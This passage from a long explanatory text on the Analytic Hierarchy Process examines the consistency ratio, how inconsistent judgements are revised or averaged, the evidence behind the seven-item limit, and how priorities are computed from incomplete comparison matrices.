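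The examples are weaker evidence of how often the method succeeds. Rozann Saaty states that she chose examples already known to be successful, so the collection can't show how many attempts failed. In two of them, she also removed an item after seeing the result. In one, electrical engineering students compared household appliances and estimated that a radio used 1.6 percent of the total electricity, when the true figure was 0.3 percent. Removing the radio improved the compatibility index from 1.46 to 1.02. AHP's rule against comparing very unequal items justifies the removal, but someone weighing school criteria has no true values to show which item to drop.

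A prediction recorded before the event is better evidence. Ten chess grandmasters answered questionnaires about the factors that decide a world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi. The resulting forecast, that Karpov would win by six games to five, was notarized before the match and proved correct, though this is only one match.

Most of the tests also lack a comparison with simpler methods. Saaty observed that a good judge gets good results with any scale, and even by estimating the values directly. Some of the success may therefore be due to the judges' skill rather than the method.

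The hardest step is extending findings about factual judgements to preferences. The air traveller's boredom depended on real distances, which existed before anyone asked about them. A parent may have no fixed ratio between the importance of "friends" and "music classes" until someone asks. Temesi (2006), in *Consistency of the decision-maker in pair-wise comparisons*, adopts a distinction that Eric Blankmeyer drew in 1987: inconsistency in judging facts reflects on people's expertise, but inconsistency in their preferences may be part of what they think. For preferences, researchers can only compare the priorities with other things the person says or chooses.

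### How well inconsistency predicts error

Mulye made such a comparison with 120 business students at a Canadian university. They used AHP to evaluate running shoes by colour, brand, style and price, and then rated or ranked five complete shoes. Mulye calculated how closely each student's AHP scores matched these ratings or rankings, and found that more consistent students had slightly better matches. The correlation between CR and match quality was between −0.21 and −0.27, depending on how he combined each student's five CRs. Together, the five CRs explained 12 percent of the variation in match quality between students.

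The true relationship may be stronger, because the software let students revise their answers to lower their CR, and Mulye had no record of who did. But there is a mathematical reason to expect a weak relationship.

Consider three items, and write ε for the error in the logarithm of each judgement. The mismatch between the indirect and the direct comparison of A and C, which determines CR, is:

ε_AB + ε_BC − ε_AC

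The geometric mean method counts the direct comparison twice and the indirect one once, so the error in the calculated ratio of A to C is:

(ε_AB + ε_BC + 2ε_AC)/3

If the three errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the covariance between these two quantities is (1 + 1 − 2)σ²/3 = 0. The covariance is also zero for the other two ratios and for larger matrices. If the errors are also normally distributed, the mismatch is independent of the error in the priorities. Among equally careful people, a low CR is therefore due to chance, and people who have one don't have more accurate priorities on average.

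CR is informative only because some people answer more carefully than others. Someone who makes large random errors tends to have both a high CR and poor priorities. *Utility of consistency measure in the analytic hierarchy process* defends the measure on these grounds, as a way for construction management researchers to make sure that questionnaires are not poorly answered. CR works better for this than for choosing between two reasonably careful sets of answers. Kazibudzki (2022), in *On estimation of priority vectors derived from inconsistent pairwise comparison matrices*, calls the assumed link between consistency and the quality of priorities "purely heuristic" and tests it with simulations. Any such simulation has to assume how errors arise, and one that leaves out steady bias will make consistency look more useful than it is.

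### Careful judges who fail

Karapetrovic and Rosenbloom argue in *A quality control approach to consistency paradoxes in the analytic hierarchy process* (1999) that the consistency check can also reject judgements from people who have been reasonable, logical and non-random.

The scale's upper limit of 9 can by itself make someone fail the consistency check. Suppose a person is certain that A is five times as important as B, B five times as important as C, and C five times as important as D. The remaining ratios are 25, 25 and 125, so the closest available answer to each is 9. The person has made no mistake, but the six answers have a CR of about 0.18. Lowering the three answers of 5 could produce a pass, but those answers were correct, so it would be better to follow Saaty's advice and put the items into separate groups.

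A high CR can come from carelessness, bad luck, the scale or a real conflict in the person's mind. It doesn't indicate which, so a failed test is a reason to talk to the person before changing any numbers.

### Asking the person again

When a person's judgements fail the consistency test, AHP software usually points to the one that fits the priorities worst, so that the person can reconsider it. The person can also start from the least consistent triad, which Mazurek considers useful for finding the judgement to revise. A triad leaves three judgements to reconsider, since any of them may be the mistaken one.

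Temesi illustrates such a conversation. Someone judges A to be twice as important as B, B nine times as important as C, and A seven times as important as C, although the first two answers imply 18. The software suggests reducing the comparison of B and C from 9 to 3.5. The person may accept this, or may stand by the 9 and decide that A and B are really equal. In a third version, the person lowers the 9 only to 6 and then changes the 2 to 1.5. The priorities depend on which answers change:

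| Response | A | B | C | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Accepts 3.5 for B against C | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Keeps 9 and makes A and B equal | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Changes 9 to 6 and 2 to 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0 |

All three revisions are perfectly consistent, so CR gives no basis for choosing between them. Only the person knows which answer was wrong. In the last case, the conversation hardly changes the priorities, but it gives the person a reason to trust them.

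The new answer is useful only if the person has thought again. Ishizaka and Siraj warn that people may change a judgement under pressure from the software, without learning why it was inconsistent. They propose checking each answer as the person enters it, and suggesting a correction if it clashes badly with earlier ones. This catches typing errors early, but it also shows people what their earlier answers imply. If someone simply copies the implied value, CR falls but the extra comparison is no longer an independent check.

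*Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction* (Antoniades and Ishizaka, 2014) tested the revision of inconsistent judgements with 31 people. Participants compared five ways of getting from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport and the distances of five cities from Portsmouth. Those whose CR was too high could revise their most inconsistent judgements one at a time. An algorithm also corrected each matrix.

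For the distances, the original ranking was closest to the truth in 20 cases, the revised one in 9 and the automatic one in 2. Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that the effort to reduce inconsistency isn't justified. But 13 participants revised nothing in this task, so their original and revised rankings were identical. If those cases count towards the 20, revision helped about as often as it did harm. The automatic correction did badly either way. For travel to the airport, participants chose the ranking that represented them best without knowing how each had been calculated. Those who had revised their answers showed no clear preference among the three.

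### Repair by algorithm

Automatic repair replaces the judgements with more consistent ones without asking anyone. A well-known algorithm by Xu and Wei, published in 1999, moves every judgement part of the way towards the ratio of the calculated priorities:

new a_ij = a_ij^p × (w_i / w_j)^(1−p)

Here p is a number between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, an answer of 8 becomes 4 if the priorities imply 2. Every discrepancy is halved on the logarithmic scale, and because CR behaves like an average of squared errors, it falls to about a quarter. A matrix with a CR of 0.20 would then have a CR of about 0.05 and pass easily.

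But the priorities stay the same. If w comes from the geometric mean method, the logarithms of the entries in each row have exactly the same average in the new matrix as in the old one, whatever the value of p. The repaired matrix therefore leads to the same decision with the same errors, and its low CR is no longer evidence about the person's judgement.

Other algorithms look for the smallest changes that make the matrix acceptable, and these changes can alter the priorities. Linares Llamas (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested whether people like the result. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, 18 students ranked cars with AHP, and an algorithm then removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. Ishizaka and Siraj report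 that Gaul and Gastes also found in 2012 that people prefer the priorities from their own inconsistent answers. These results measure satisfaction, and people may simply like the answers they gave first. Still, a correction that the person rejects is hard to justify when the aim is to represent their preferences. Temesi adds that decision-makers sometimes find a repaired matrix very artificial and can't relate it to their own answers.

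Raharjo, Halim and Wanto (2001), in *Evaluating comparison between consistency improving method and resurvey in AHP*, compared Xu and Wei's algorithm for improving consistency with asking people again. Seven respondents produced 123 matrices for three decisions, and 32 of these were too inconsistent. The algorithm could repair only 15 without exceeding its limits on how far answers may change. For ten of those 15, the ranking from the repaired matrix agreed significantly with the ranking from the repeat survey.

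Even when the two rankings agree, the weights can differ widely. In Raharjo and colleagues' example, the second survey and the algorithmic repair each bring a five-item matrix with a CR of 0.18 just under 0.1, and the resulting rankings count as significantly alike. Yet one item has a weight of 0.29 after the second survey and 0.09 after the repair. The algorithm stays close to the original priorities, so it can't correct an answer the person regrets. The second survey does contain new information, though it isn't necessarily right either.

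The best defence of automatic repair comes from Hurley and Finan (1997). They simulated a person who is unsure of their preferences but whose judgements are right on average, and they argue that artificially lowering the CR of a matrix that already passes makes the analysis more reliable. This is possible because a repair that changes the priorities is in effect another way of averaging the judgements, and some ways of averaging suit certain kinds of error better than others. But if the errors are independent, equally large and normally distributed in logarithms, the geometric mean already makes the best unbiased use of the answers, so a repair can gain little. The defence also depends on the judgements being right on average. A repair can't remove a steady bias, and it may erase a conflict that the person would want to know about.

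### Averaging a group's judgements

Groups often combine their members' answers before calculating priorities. They usually take the geometric mean of the answers to each comparison, which keeps the two halves of the matrix reciprocal. If one person answers 2 and another 8, the group's answer is 4.

If group members' errors are independent, averaging the judgements of m people divides the average squared error by m and the consistency ratio (CR) by about the same factor. For example, ten people who each have a CR of 0.3 would all fail the consistency test individually, but their combined matrix would have a CR of about 0.03.

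Part of this improvement is real, because random errors cancel out and the typical error in the group's priorities falls by a factor of about three. But averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a factor of 3, and another has exactly the opposite preferences. Each has a CR of about 1.3, worse than the average random matrix. Their combined matrix contains only ones, so its CR is zero and all three options tie, although neither person rated any two of them as equal.

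On a log scale, a group's mismatch in any triad is the average of its members' mismatches. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the group's geometric consistency index can't exceed the average of its members' indices. A low index for a large group is therefore weak evidence that its members judged carefully.

Combining judgements doesn't cancel out errors that everyone shares. If a hundred people all believe that each item is five times as important as the next, as in the earlier example, the group's CR is 0.18, the same as one person's. A high CR in a large group is a sign of a common cause, such as the limit of the scale or a shared tendency to understate large ratios. To find careless members or real disagreements, the group has to look at each person's CR and the spread of answers to each question before combining the answers.

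## Why is seven given as the limit, and does the evidence support it?

Supporters of AHP also use consistency to justify limiting the number of items in a comparison matrix, usually to about seven, though versions of the rule differ. Saaty and Ozdemir (2003), in *Why the magic number seven plus or minus two*, argue for no more than seven items and then conclude that the limit is seven plus or minus two. BPMSG's *AHP and the Magical Number Seven Plus or Minus Two* advises against more than nine criteria, although the developer's spreadsheet accepts ten and the online program accepts 15. These differences matter because comparing nine items takes 15 more comparisons than comparing seven.

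### Miller's two limits

The number comes from the psychologist George Miller. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Miller's Tale*, he was working on separate projects on absolute judgement and immediate memory when the Eastern Psychological Association invited him to speak. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) discusses both because a number close to seven appeared in each.

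Absolute judgement means identifying something on its own, with nothing beside it for comparison. In one experiment, listeners heard a single tone and had to say which of a numbered set it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. However many tones the set contained, their answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits of information. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities, so 2.5 bits correspond to about six tones. Other properties gave similar results:

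| What people judged | Bits | Categories they could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 | about 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 9 or 10 |

Across the properties Miller reviewed, the average was 6.5 categories and the range was 3 to 15. The limit applies only to things that differ in a single respect. When experimenters varied six properties of a sound at once, listeners could identify about 150 different sounds.

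The span of immediate memory is the number of items a person can repeat after hearing them once. Miller first suspected that it had the same cause as the limit on absolute judgement. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which contain 23 bits in total. A word chosen at random from a list of 1,000 contains about 10 bits, so if the amount of information set the limit, people should remember only two or three such words. In the experiment they remembered about five. They also remembered only about nine binary digits, which contain one bit each.

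Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly fixed number of "chunks", or familiar units, however much information each one contains. People can therefore remember more by making the chunks larger. One experimenter trained himself to repeat about 40 binary digits by grouping them and giving each group a name.

Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the two limits as aspects of one process. He suspected that the recurrence of seven was only a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

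Neither limit applies directly to the size of a comparison matrix. The limit on absolute judgement is about how many grades of one property people can recognize, so it is more relevant to the number of grades on an answer scale than to the number of items. Miller also listed relative judgement first among the ways to get around this limit, and pairwise comparisons are relative judgements. The memory limit would matter if people had to keep the whole set in mind, but each AHP question involves only two items and the property on which they are compared.

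Later research also lowered the memory figure. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, brought together a wide range of data and put capacity at three to five chunks. Cowan thought Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Part of the difference comes from silent rehearsal. In an experiment by Chen and Cowan, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who were prevented from rehearsing recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs they had learned well. Psychologists still debate how to define and measure the limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. But if memory did determine the size of a matrix, current research would support a limit of about four items, not seven.

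### Saaty and Ozdemir's argument

Saaty and Ozdemir needed a separate argument to connect Miller's number with AHP. Özdemir (2017), in *Seven*, a tribute to Saaty by his co-author, recalls that it was "difficult to make the connections". Their main argument has five steps:

1. Priorities are more likely to be valid if they rest on many redundant comparisons, which favours large matrices.
2. Redundant comparisons create inconsistency, which favours small ones.
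3. To reduce inconsistency, people have to find the worst judgement and change it. They can do this when the inconsistency is large, but not when it is small.
4. The random index (RI), the average consistency index of randomly filled matrices, rises more and more slowly as the number of items grows.
5. After the seventh item, each further item raises RI by less than 0.10. Saaty and Ozdemir conclude that people can then no longer tell which judgement to correct, so the matrix should have no more than seven items.

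Özdemir gives these figures:

| Items | RI | Increase over one item fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.04 |

The threshold of 0.10 for the consistency ratio (CR) comes from an argument about orders of magnitude. Changing a measurement between 1 and 10 by a whole unit alters it substantially, while changing it by a hundredth makes no practical difference. A change of about a tenth is large enough to notice but small enough to leave the original value recognizable. Özdemir uses the same reasoning to defend the threshold.

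Saaty (2016), in *Seven is the Magic Number in Nature*, extended the argument to engines, juries and the organs of the body. He proposed that no component of a complex system should have more than seven or eight interacting parts. For example, a mechanic can find a cylinder that is out of step more easily in an engine with few cylinders than in one with many. He also retold Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, in which the successful one assembles his watches from units of about ten parts. The parable is a good argument for dividing a large system into groups, but it works just as well with ten parts as with seven.

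### The cut-off depends on the table and the scale

The cut-off at seven is partly a result of rounding. In the more precise table used by Ágoston and Csató, RI is 1.249 for six items and 1.341 for seven. The difference is 0.092, which is below 0.10, so the limit would be six if the rule were applied strictly. The limit also depends on the threshold chosen, since a threshold of 0.05 would allow eight items and one of 0.20 would allow only five.

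RI also depends on the highest answer the scale allows, because a higher ceiling makes random answers contradict each other more. A standard approximation for the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix shows roughly how much difference this makes:

RI ≈ (μ − 1) − (μ − 1/μ)/(n − 1)

Here μ is the average of all the permitted answers, including the reciprocals. On the 1-to-9 scale it is 2.75, which gives an RI of 1.36 for seven items and 1.49 for ten, close to the simulated values of 1.341 and 1.486. The nth item then raises RI by about (μ − 1/μ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)). Applying the threshold of 0.10 to scales with other ceilings gives these results:

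| Highest answer | Average answer, μ | Last item that raises RI by at least 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.81 | fifth |
| 9 | 2.75 | sixth |
| 15 | 4.22 | seventh or eighth |
| 30 | 7.93 | tenth |

The cut-off therefore depends on the scale's ceiling. Saaty could defend the ceiling of 9 by arguing that people can't reliably compare items that differ by much more than that, but the limit on items would then rest on a disputed scale. The defence is also partly circular, because one of Saaty's reasons for having nine grades was that they fall within Miller's range of seven plus or minus two.

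### Can people find the worst judgement in a large matrix?

A larger problem is that RI describes random matrices. Its increase from one matrix size to the next shows how much more inconsistent random answers become on average, not how easily a person can find a mistake.

A simple example does measure this. Suppose all the judgements in a matrix are consistent except one, which is three times too high. The geometric mean method moves the priorities slightly towards the wrong answer. The remaining gap between that answer and the priorities is a factor of 3^((n−2)/n), while no other answer is off by more than a factor of 3^(1/n):

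| Items | Gap for the wrong answer | Largest gap for any other answer | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | factor of 1.73 | factor of 1.32 | 0.058 |
| 7 | factor of 2.19 | factor of 1.17 | 0.016 |
| 9 | factor of 2.35 | factor of 1.13 | 0.010 |
| 15 | factor of 2.59 | factor of 1.08 | 0.003 |

Saaty and Ozdemir are right that the overall measure becomes less sensitive. With 15 items, the mistake barely affects CR. But the wrong answer is easier to spot in the larger matrix, because it conflicts with more of the other answers. It will be at the top of the list of gaps that AHP software can produce.

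In practice, every answer is likely to be slightly wrong, which strengthens Saaty and Ozdemir's case. If all the gaps are about the same size, each answer accounts for 17 percent of the inconsistency in a four-item matrix, 5 percent in a seven-item matrix and 3 percent in a nine-item matrix. Correcting one answer in a large matrix then reduces the inconsistency only slightly, and the person may have no good reason to choose that answer over another. However, each uncorrected error also distorts the priorities less. The benefit of correcting a single answer shrinks gradually as the matrix grows, with no sudden change at seven.

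Wedley also objects that people who look at two items at a time don't use whatever capacity they have for keeping seven in mind, and would rather show them all the items at once. A defender of the limit could answer that the comparisons aren't completely separate. Someone who calls one item "three times" as important as another should use the phrase in the same way throughout the matrix, and this may become harder as the set grows. That is plausible, but it is a claim about behaviour that RI can't confirm.

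### The argument from stability

Saaty and Ozdemir's second argument is that the eigenvector is stable only when the items are few and similar. It uses a formula from James Wilkinson's 1965 book on eigenvalues, which estimates how much the priorities change when the judgements in a consistent matrix change slightly:

Δw_1 = Σ_j [ v_jᵀ ΔA w_1 / ((λ_1 − λ_j) v_jᵀ w_j) ] w_j

The sum runs from j = 2 to n. ΔA is the change in the matrix, and w_1 is the principal eigenvector, which contains the priorities. The other w_j are the remaining eigenvectors, and λ_1 to λ_n are the eigenvalues. The v_j are the left eigenvectors, which multiply the matrix from the left instead of the right. The superscript ᵀ means that a column is written as a row, so v_jᵀ w_j is a single number.

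Each of the other eigenvectors shifts the priorities in its own direction. The shift is large if λ_j is close to λ_1 or if v_jᵀ w_j is small. Özdemir concludes that the priorities are stable if the sum has few terms, the principal eigenvalue is well separated from the others, and none of the products v_jᵀ w_j is small. On this account, the last condition requires items of similar size, so that no priority is very small.

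But the formula favours larger matrices. In a consistent matrix, λ_1 equals n and all the other eigenvalues are zero, so the separation between them grows with every item. If ε_ij is the small proportion by which the judgement a_ij changes, the formula simplifies to:

Δw_i / w_i = (ε_i1 + ε_i2 + … + ε_in)/n

A 10 percent error in one answer changes a priority calculated from it by about 2.5 percent with four items, but by only 1.4 percent with seven. Each priority depends on more answers in a larger matrix, but if their errors are independent, they partly cancel out. With n items, the typical error in the ratio of two priorities is then √(2/n) times that in a single answer. This makes it 71 percent as large with four items, 53 percent with seven and 37 percent with 15.

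The simplified formula also doesn't depend on the size of the items. An error of 10 percent has the same proportional effect whether the two items are nearly equal or very different. It is still better to compare similar items because large ratios are hard to judge and may exceed the scale's limit, but these reasons don't depend on the stability of the eigenvector.

A better argument for small matrices is that larger sets contain more near ties. Suppose the items are evenly spaced in ratio, with the largest nine times the smallest. Neighbouring items then differ by a factor of 1.73 with five items, 1.32 with nine and 1.17 with 15. If each answer is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the chance of ranking a particular pair of neighbours in the wrong order is about 2 percent with five items, 8 percent with nine and 14 percent with 15. The ratios become more accurate as the matrix grows, but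 the order of close neighbours becomes less certain. Splitting the list into smaller groups doesn't solve this, because the items are just as close and there are fewer comparisons to separate them.

### An experiment with four, six and eight items

Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, tested the effect of matrix size with 227 students in Budapest. Each student filled in two matrices, one comparing the areas of countries on an imaginary map and the other comparing how much they liked different summer houses. Some students compared four items of each kind, some six and some eight. They answered in a leaflet with one comparison on each page and couldn't turn back to earlier answers.

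This table shows the average CRs. It also uses the approximation from the section on the consistency ratio to convert them into the typical error in one answer and the typical error in the ratio of two priorities:

| | 4 items | 6 items | 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summer houses:** average CR | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.126 |
| Error in one answer | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.9 | factor of 2.0 |
| Error in a ratio of priorities | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.4 |
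| **Maps:** average CR | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Error in one answer | factor of 1.17 | factor of 1.19 | factor of 1.25 |
| Error in a ratio of priorities | factor of 1.12 | factor of 1.11 | factor of 1.12 |

Larger matrices were less consistent for both tasks, and the effect was statistically significant. But the kind of question mattered far more than the number of items. The students were roughly ten times as inconsistent about houses as about maps, and their comparisons of four houses had a much higher average CR than their comparisons of eight countries.

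The converted figures suggest that individual answers became somewhat less accurate as the set grew, but the extra comparisons made up for this, so the priorities seem to have been about as accurate with eight items as with four. This estimate assumes random, independent errors, so it leaves out any steady bias. The approximation is also rough for the houses because the errors there are large.

The average CR for houses rose by 0.012 between four and six items and by 0.023 between six and eight. The increase for maps was also larger between six and eight. This pattern is consistent with a limit near seven, but three sizes can't establish where a change begins. Different students also worked on each size, and the items added to the longer lists may be harder to compare.

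Other measures rose more steeply, mainly because larger matrices offer more opportunities for contradiction. Koczkodaj's index, which measures the inconsistency of the worst triad, rose from 0.63 for four houses to 0.88 for eight. Four houses form only 4 triads, while six form 20 and eight form 56, so with more houses the worst triad tends to be more inconsistent even if people judge equally well.

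The same applies to cycles of preference. Bozóki and colleagues found at least one cycle in 38 of the 454 matrices: one with four items, seven with six and 30 with eight. That is under 1 percent of the four-item matrices and 19 percent of the eight-item ones. Per triad, however, the rates are about 0.2 percent for four and six items and 0.3 percent for eight. This small difference could reflect poorer judgement or more near ties in the larger sets.

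### Does the order of the questions matter?

If people relied on memory to keep their answers consistent, the order of the questions should make a difference. Bozóki and colleagues tried three orders. In the sequential order, people compared the first item with each of the others, then the second with each of those remaining, and so on. Another group received the questions in random order. The third order, which Ross proposed in 1934, keeps appearances of the same item as far apart as possible and balances how often each item comes first in a pair.

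The sequential order should make related answers easiest to remember, and Ross's order should make them hardest to remember. For eight houses, the average CR was 0.125 with the sequential order, 0.120 with the random order and 0.133 with Ross's order. The effect of order on CR wasn't statistically significant in the experiment as a whole. This is indirect evidence against a memory limit, since the students were about as consistent when related questions were far apart. However, they could see the houses and countries on a screen, so they didn't have to remember them.

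### Fatigue

Bozóki and colleagues considered tiredness a possible reason for inconsistency in larger matrices. Their records can be used to test this because they calculated the CR after each answer as well as at the end. For an incomplete matrix, they filled the gaps with the values that made it as consistent as possible.

The first five answers about six items can't contradict each other if they link all the items together. Each further answer is a cross-check on the earlier ones. If people answer with the same care throughout, each cross-check should add about the same amount to the consistency ratio (CR), but if they tire and become careless, later answers should add more.

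For six houses in random order, the average CR slightly less than doubled, from 0.050 after ten answers to 0.095 after 15, while the number of cross-checks doubled from five to ten. The other two orders gave almost the same pattern for houses. Across the whole experiment, Bozóki and colleagues found that CR rose in a straight line, with no significant upward curve. The students therefore showed no clear sign of tiring within a matrix, even though the largest had 28 comparisons.

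Wedley's study of distances from Singapore used a longer task, in which 42 students each made 84 comparisons, 28 for each of three sets of eight cities. On average, they took 44 seconds per comparison for the first 11 in a set and 33 seconds for the other 17. Wedley attributes the difference to familiarity with the task. Faster answers could also be a sign of declining attention, but the priorities from all 28 comparisons were significantly more accurate than those from the first 11.

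At least two students were exceptions. After the first 11 comparisons, they made mistakes about which of two cities was farther away, and their priorities became less accurate as they continued. Wedley suggests that ranking the cities first might have prevented this.

Neither study rules out fatigue in ordinary use. The students in Singapore were competing for a prize for accuracy, and a session in Budapest lasted only about 25 minutes. Employees who fill in a long questionnaire about company strategy may lose interest sooner. Wedley reports complaints about repetition and loss of attention, which are evidence that this happens but don't show how many comparisons it takes. Fatigue also depends on the total number of questions a person answers, so it can't by itself justify a limit on the size of one matrix. Someone who fills in seven matrices of seven items makes 147 comparisons, more than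 the 105 needed for a single matrix of 15.

### How much time do the extra items cost?

Time is the best-supported limit, because the number of comparisons can be calculated and researchers have measured how long each one takes. The students in Budapest who had eight items made 56 comparisons in all. If their sessions lasted the usual 25 minutes, they spent at most 27 seconds on each comparison, less than the 35 to 37 seconds that Millet and Wedley measured.

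At 36 seconds per comparison, one matrix takes this long:

| Items | Comparisons | Time | Extra time for the last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 13 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 8 | 28 | 17 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 9 | 36 | 22 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 12 | 66 | 40 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 15 | 105 | 63 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

Each new item adds slightly more work than the one before, with no sudden jump at seven. A sensible maximum depends on how many matrices the hierarchy contains, how many people fill them in and how much their time is worth. Seven is a reasonable default when people have several matrices to complete. For a single important matrix, the evidence gives no reason to reject an eighth or ninth item if the participants are willing to spend another four or five minutes on each.

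## How are priorities computed when some comparisons are missing?

For twelve items, making only the minimum of 11 comparisons instead of all 66 cuts the time from about 40 minutes to less than seven. That saves far more time than leaving out an item or two. *Missing preferences in pairwise comparison matrices* (Ojala, 2015) lists two other reasons for skipping comparisons, which Patrick Harker gave in 1987. People may not know enough to compare two items, in which case leaving a blank can be better than guessing. They may also not want to state a preference openly, for example between profit and employee safety.

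A comparison matrix with missing entries is called incomplete, and the usual formulas for priorities don't work on it. For example, taking the geometric mean of only the answers present in a row would overrate an item that happened to be compared only with weak items.

### The comparison graph

A comparison graph shows which answers are available. It has a point for each item and a line for each pair that the person judged. This is the four-item matrix from the section on priorities, without the comparisons of item 1 with item 4 and of item 2 with item 3:

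| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 1 | 3 | 4 | – |
| **Item 2** | 1/3 | 1 | – | 5 |
| **Item 3** | 1/4 | – | 1 | 3 |
| **Item 4** | – | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

Its graph is a square, with lines from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The two missing comparisons are the diagonals.

The answers determine the priorities if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that its lines link every point to every other, directly or through other points.

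If the graph is unconnected, the answers don't show how the items in one group compare with those in another. Suppose someone compares A, B and C with each other, and D only with E. Multiplying the priorities of A, B and C by ten changes none of the ratios the person judged, so the new priorities fit the answers exactly as well as the old ones.

For the geometric mean method, a connected graph is also enough to make the priorities unique. Suppose two different sets of log-priorities both had the smallest possible sum of squared errors. If they implied different ratios for any judged pair, their average would have a smaller sum, because a squared error grows more than proportionally with the error. The two sets must therefore agree on the ratio of every judged pair, so moving from one set to the other shifts the log-priorities at both ends of each line by the same amount. In a connected graph,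 every item's log-priority must then shift by the same amount, and the difference disappears once the priorities are scaled to add up to 1. Bozóki, Fülöp and Rónyai (2010), in *On optimal completions of incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, proved that the same condition applies to the eigenvector version described below.

The graph always stays connected if fewer than n − 1 comparisons are missing. To separate a group of k items from the rest, all k(n − k) comparisons between them must be missing, and this number is never less than n − 1. With seven items, for example, any five of the 21 comparisons can be missing without disconnecting the graph. A spanning tree has only n − 1 comparisons, and removing any one of them disconnects it.

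### Harker's auxiliary matrix

Harker's best-known method needs no values for the gaps. If the person had answered a missing question in perfect agreement with the priorities, the answer would have been w_i/w_j. In the eigenvector equation, the entry a_ij is multiplied by w_j, so this answer would contribute (w_i/w_j) × w_j = w_i to row i. Adding 1 to the diagonal entry of the row has the same effect. Harker therefore puts a zero in each gap and adds 1 to the diagonal for every gap in the row:

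| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **Item 2** | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **Item 3** | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Item 4** | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 2 |

The principal eigenvector of this auxiliary matrix gives priorities of 0.601, 0.212, 0.142 and 0.045.

If the answers are consistent, the method gives the same priorities as a complete set of comparisons would. Ojala starts with a consistent matrix for four items with priorities of 0.07, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.43, deletes two of the six answers, and gets exactly the same priorities from the auxiliary matrix.

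Harker published another procedure in the same year that fills each gap with the geometric mean of the values from all the indirect routes between the two items, then applies the ordinary eigenvector method. In the example, the two routes from item 1 to item 4 give 15 and 12, so the procedure fills the gap with 13.4. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) distinguish between Harker's two procedures in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*.

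### The geometric mean method with gaps

With gaps, the geometric mean method simply leaves the missing pairs out of its sum of squared errors. Write x_i for log w_i again, and d_i for the number of items that the person compared with item i. At the minimum, the errors in each row cancel out, which gives one linear equation per item:

d_i x_i − Σ_j x_j = Σ_j log a_ij

Both sums cover only the items compared with item i. In the example, each item has two such comparisons, and the equations are:

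- 2x_1 − x_2 − x_3 = log(3 × 4) = 2.485
- 2x_2 − x_1 − x_4 = log(1/3 × 5) = 0.511
- 2x_3 − x_1 − x_4 = log(1/4 × 3) = −0.288
- 2x_4 − x_2 − x_3 = log(1/5 × 1/3) = −2.708

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so one equation is redundant and one x is free. Setting x_4 = 0, the last equation gives x_2 + x_3 = 2.708. The first then gives x_1 = 2.597, and the other two give x_2 = 1.554 and x_3 = 1.154. Converting these back from logarithms and dividing by their total produces the priorities:

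| | All six answers | Four answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 0.553 | 0.601 |
| **Item 2** | 0.247 | 0.212 |
| **Item 3** | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| **Item 4** | 0.057 | 0.045 |

The order of the items is the same, but item 1 is now 13.4 times as important as item 4 instead of 9.7 times, because the person's direct answer of 7 no longer lowers the ratio. A value calculated for a gap summarizes the other answers, so it may be far from what the person would have said. For the other gap, the calculated value of 1.5 is closer to the person's answer of 2.

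Csató and Bozóki report a proof that the incomplete method still gives the geometric mean of the priorities from all the spanning trees of the comparison graph. The square has four spanning trees, each leaving out one side. In two of them, item 1 is 15 times as important as item 4, and in the other two it is 12 times as important, so the geometric mean is again 13.4.

### Filling the gaps to minimize λmax

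Another approach is to fill the gaps with the values that make the completed matrix as consistent as possible. Bozóki and colleagues credit this idea to Shiraishi, Obata and Daigo, who measured consistency by λmax. The principal eigenvector of the completed matrix then gives the priorities as usual.

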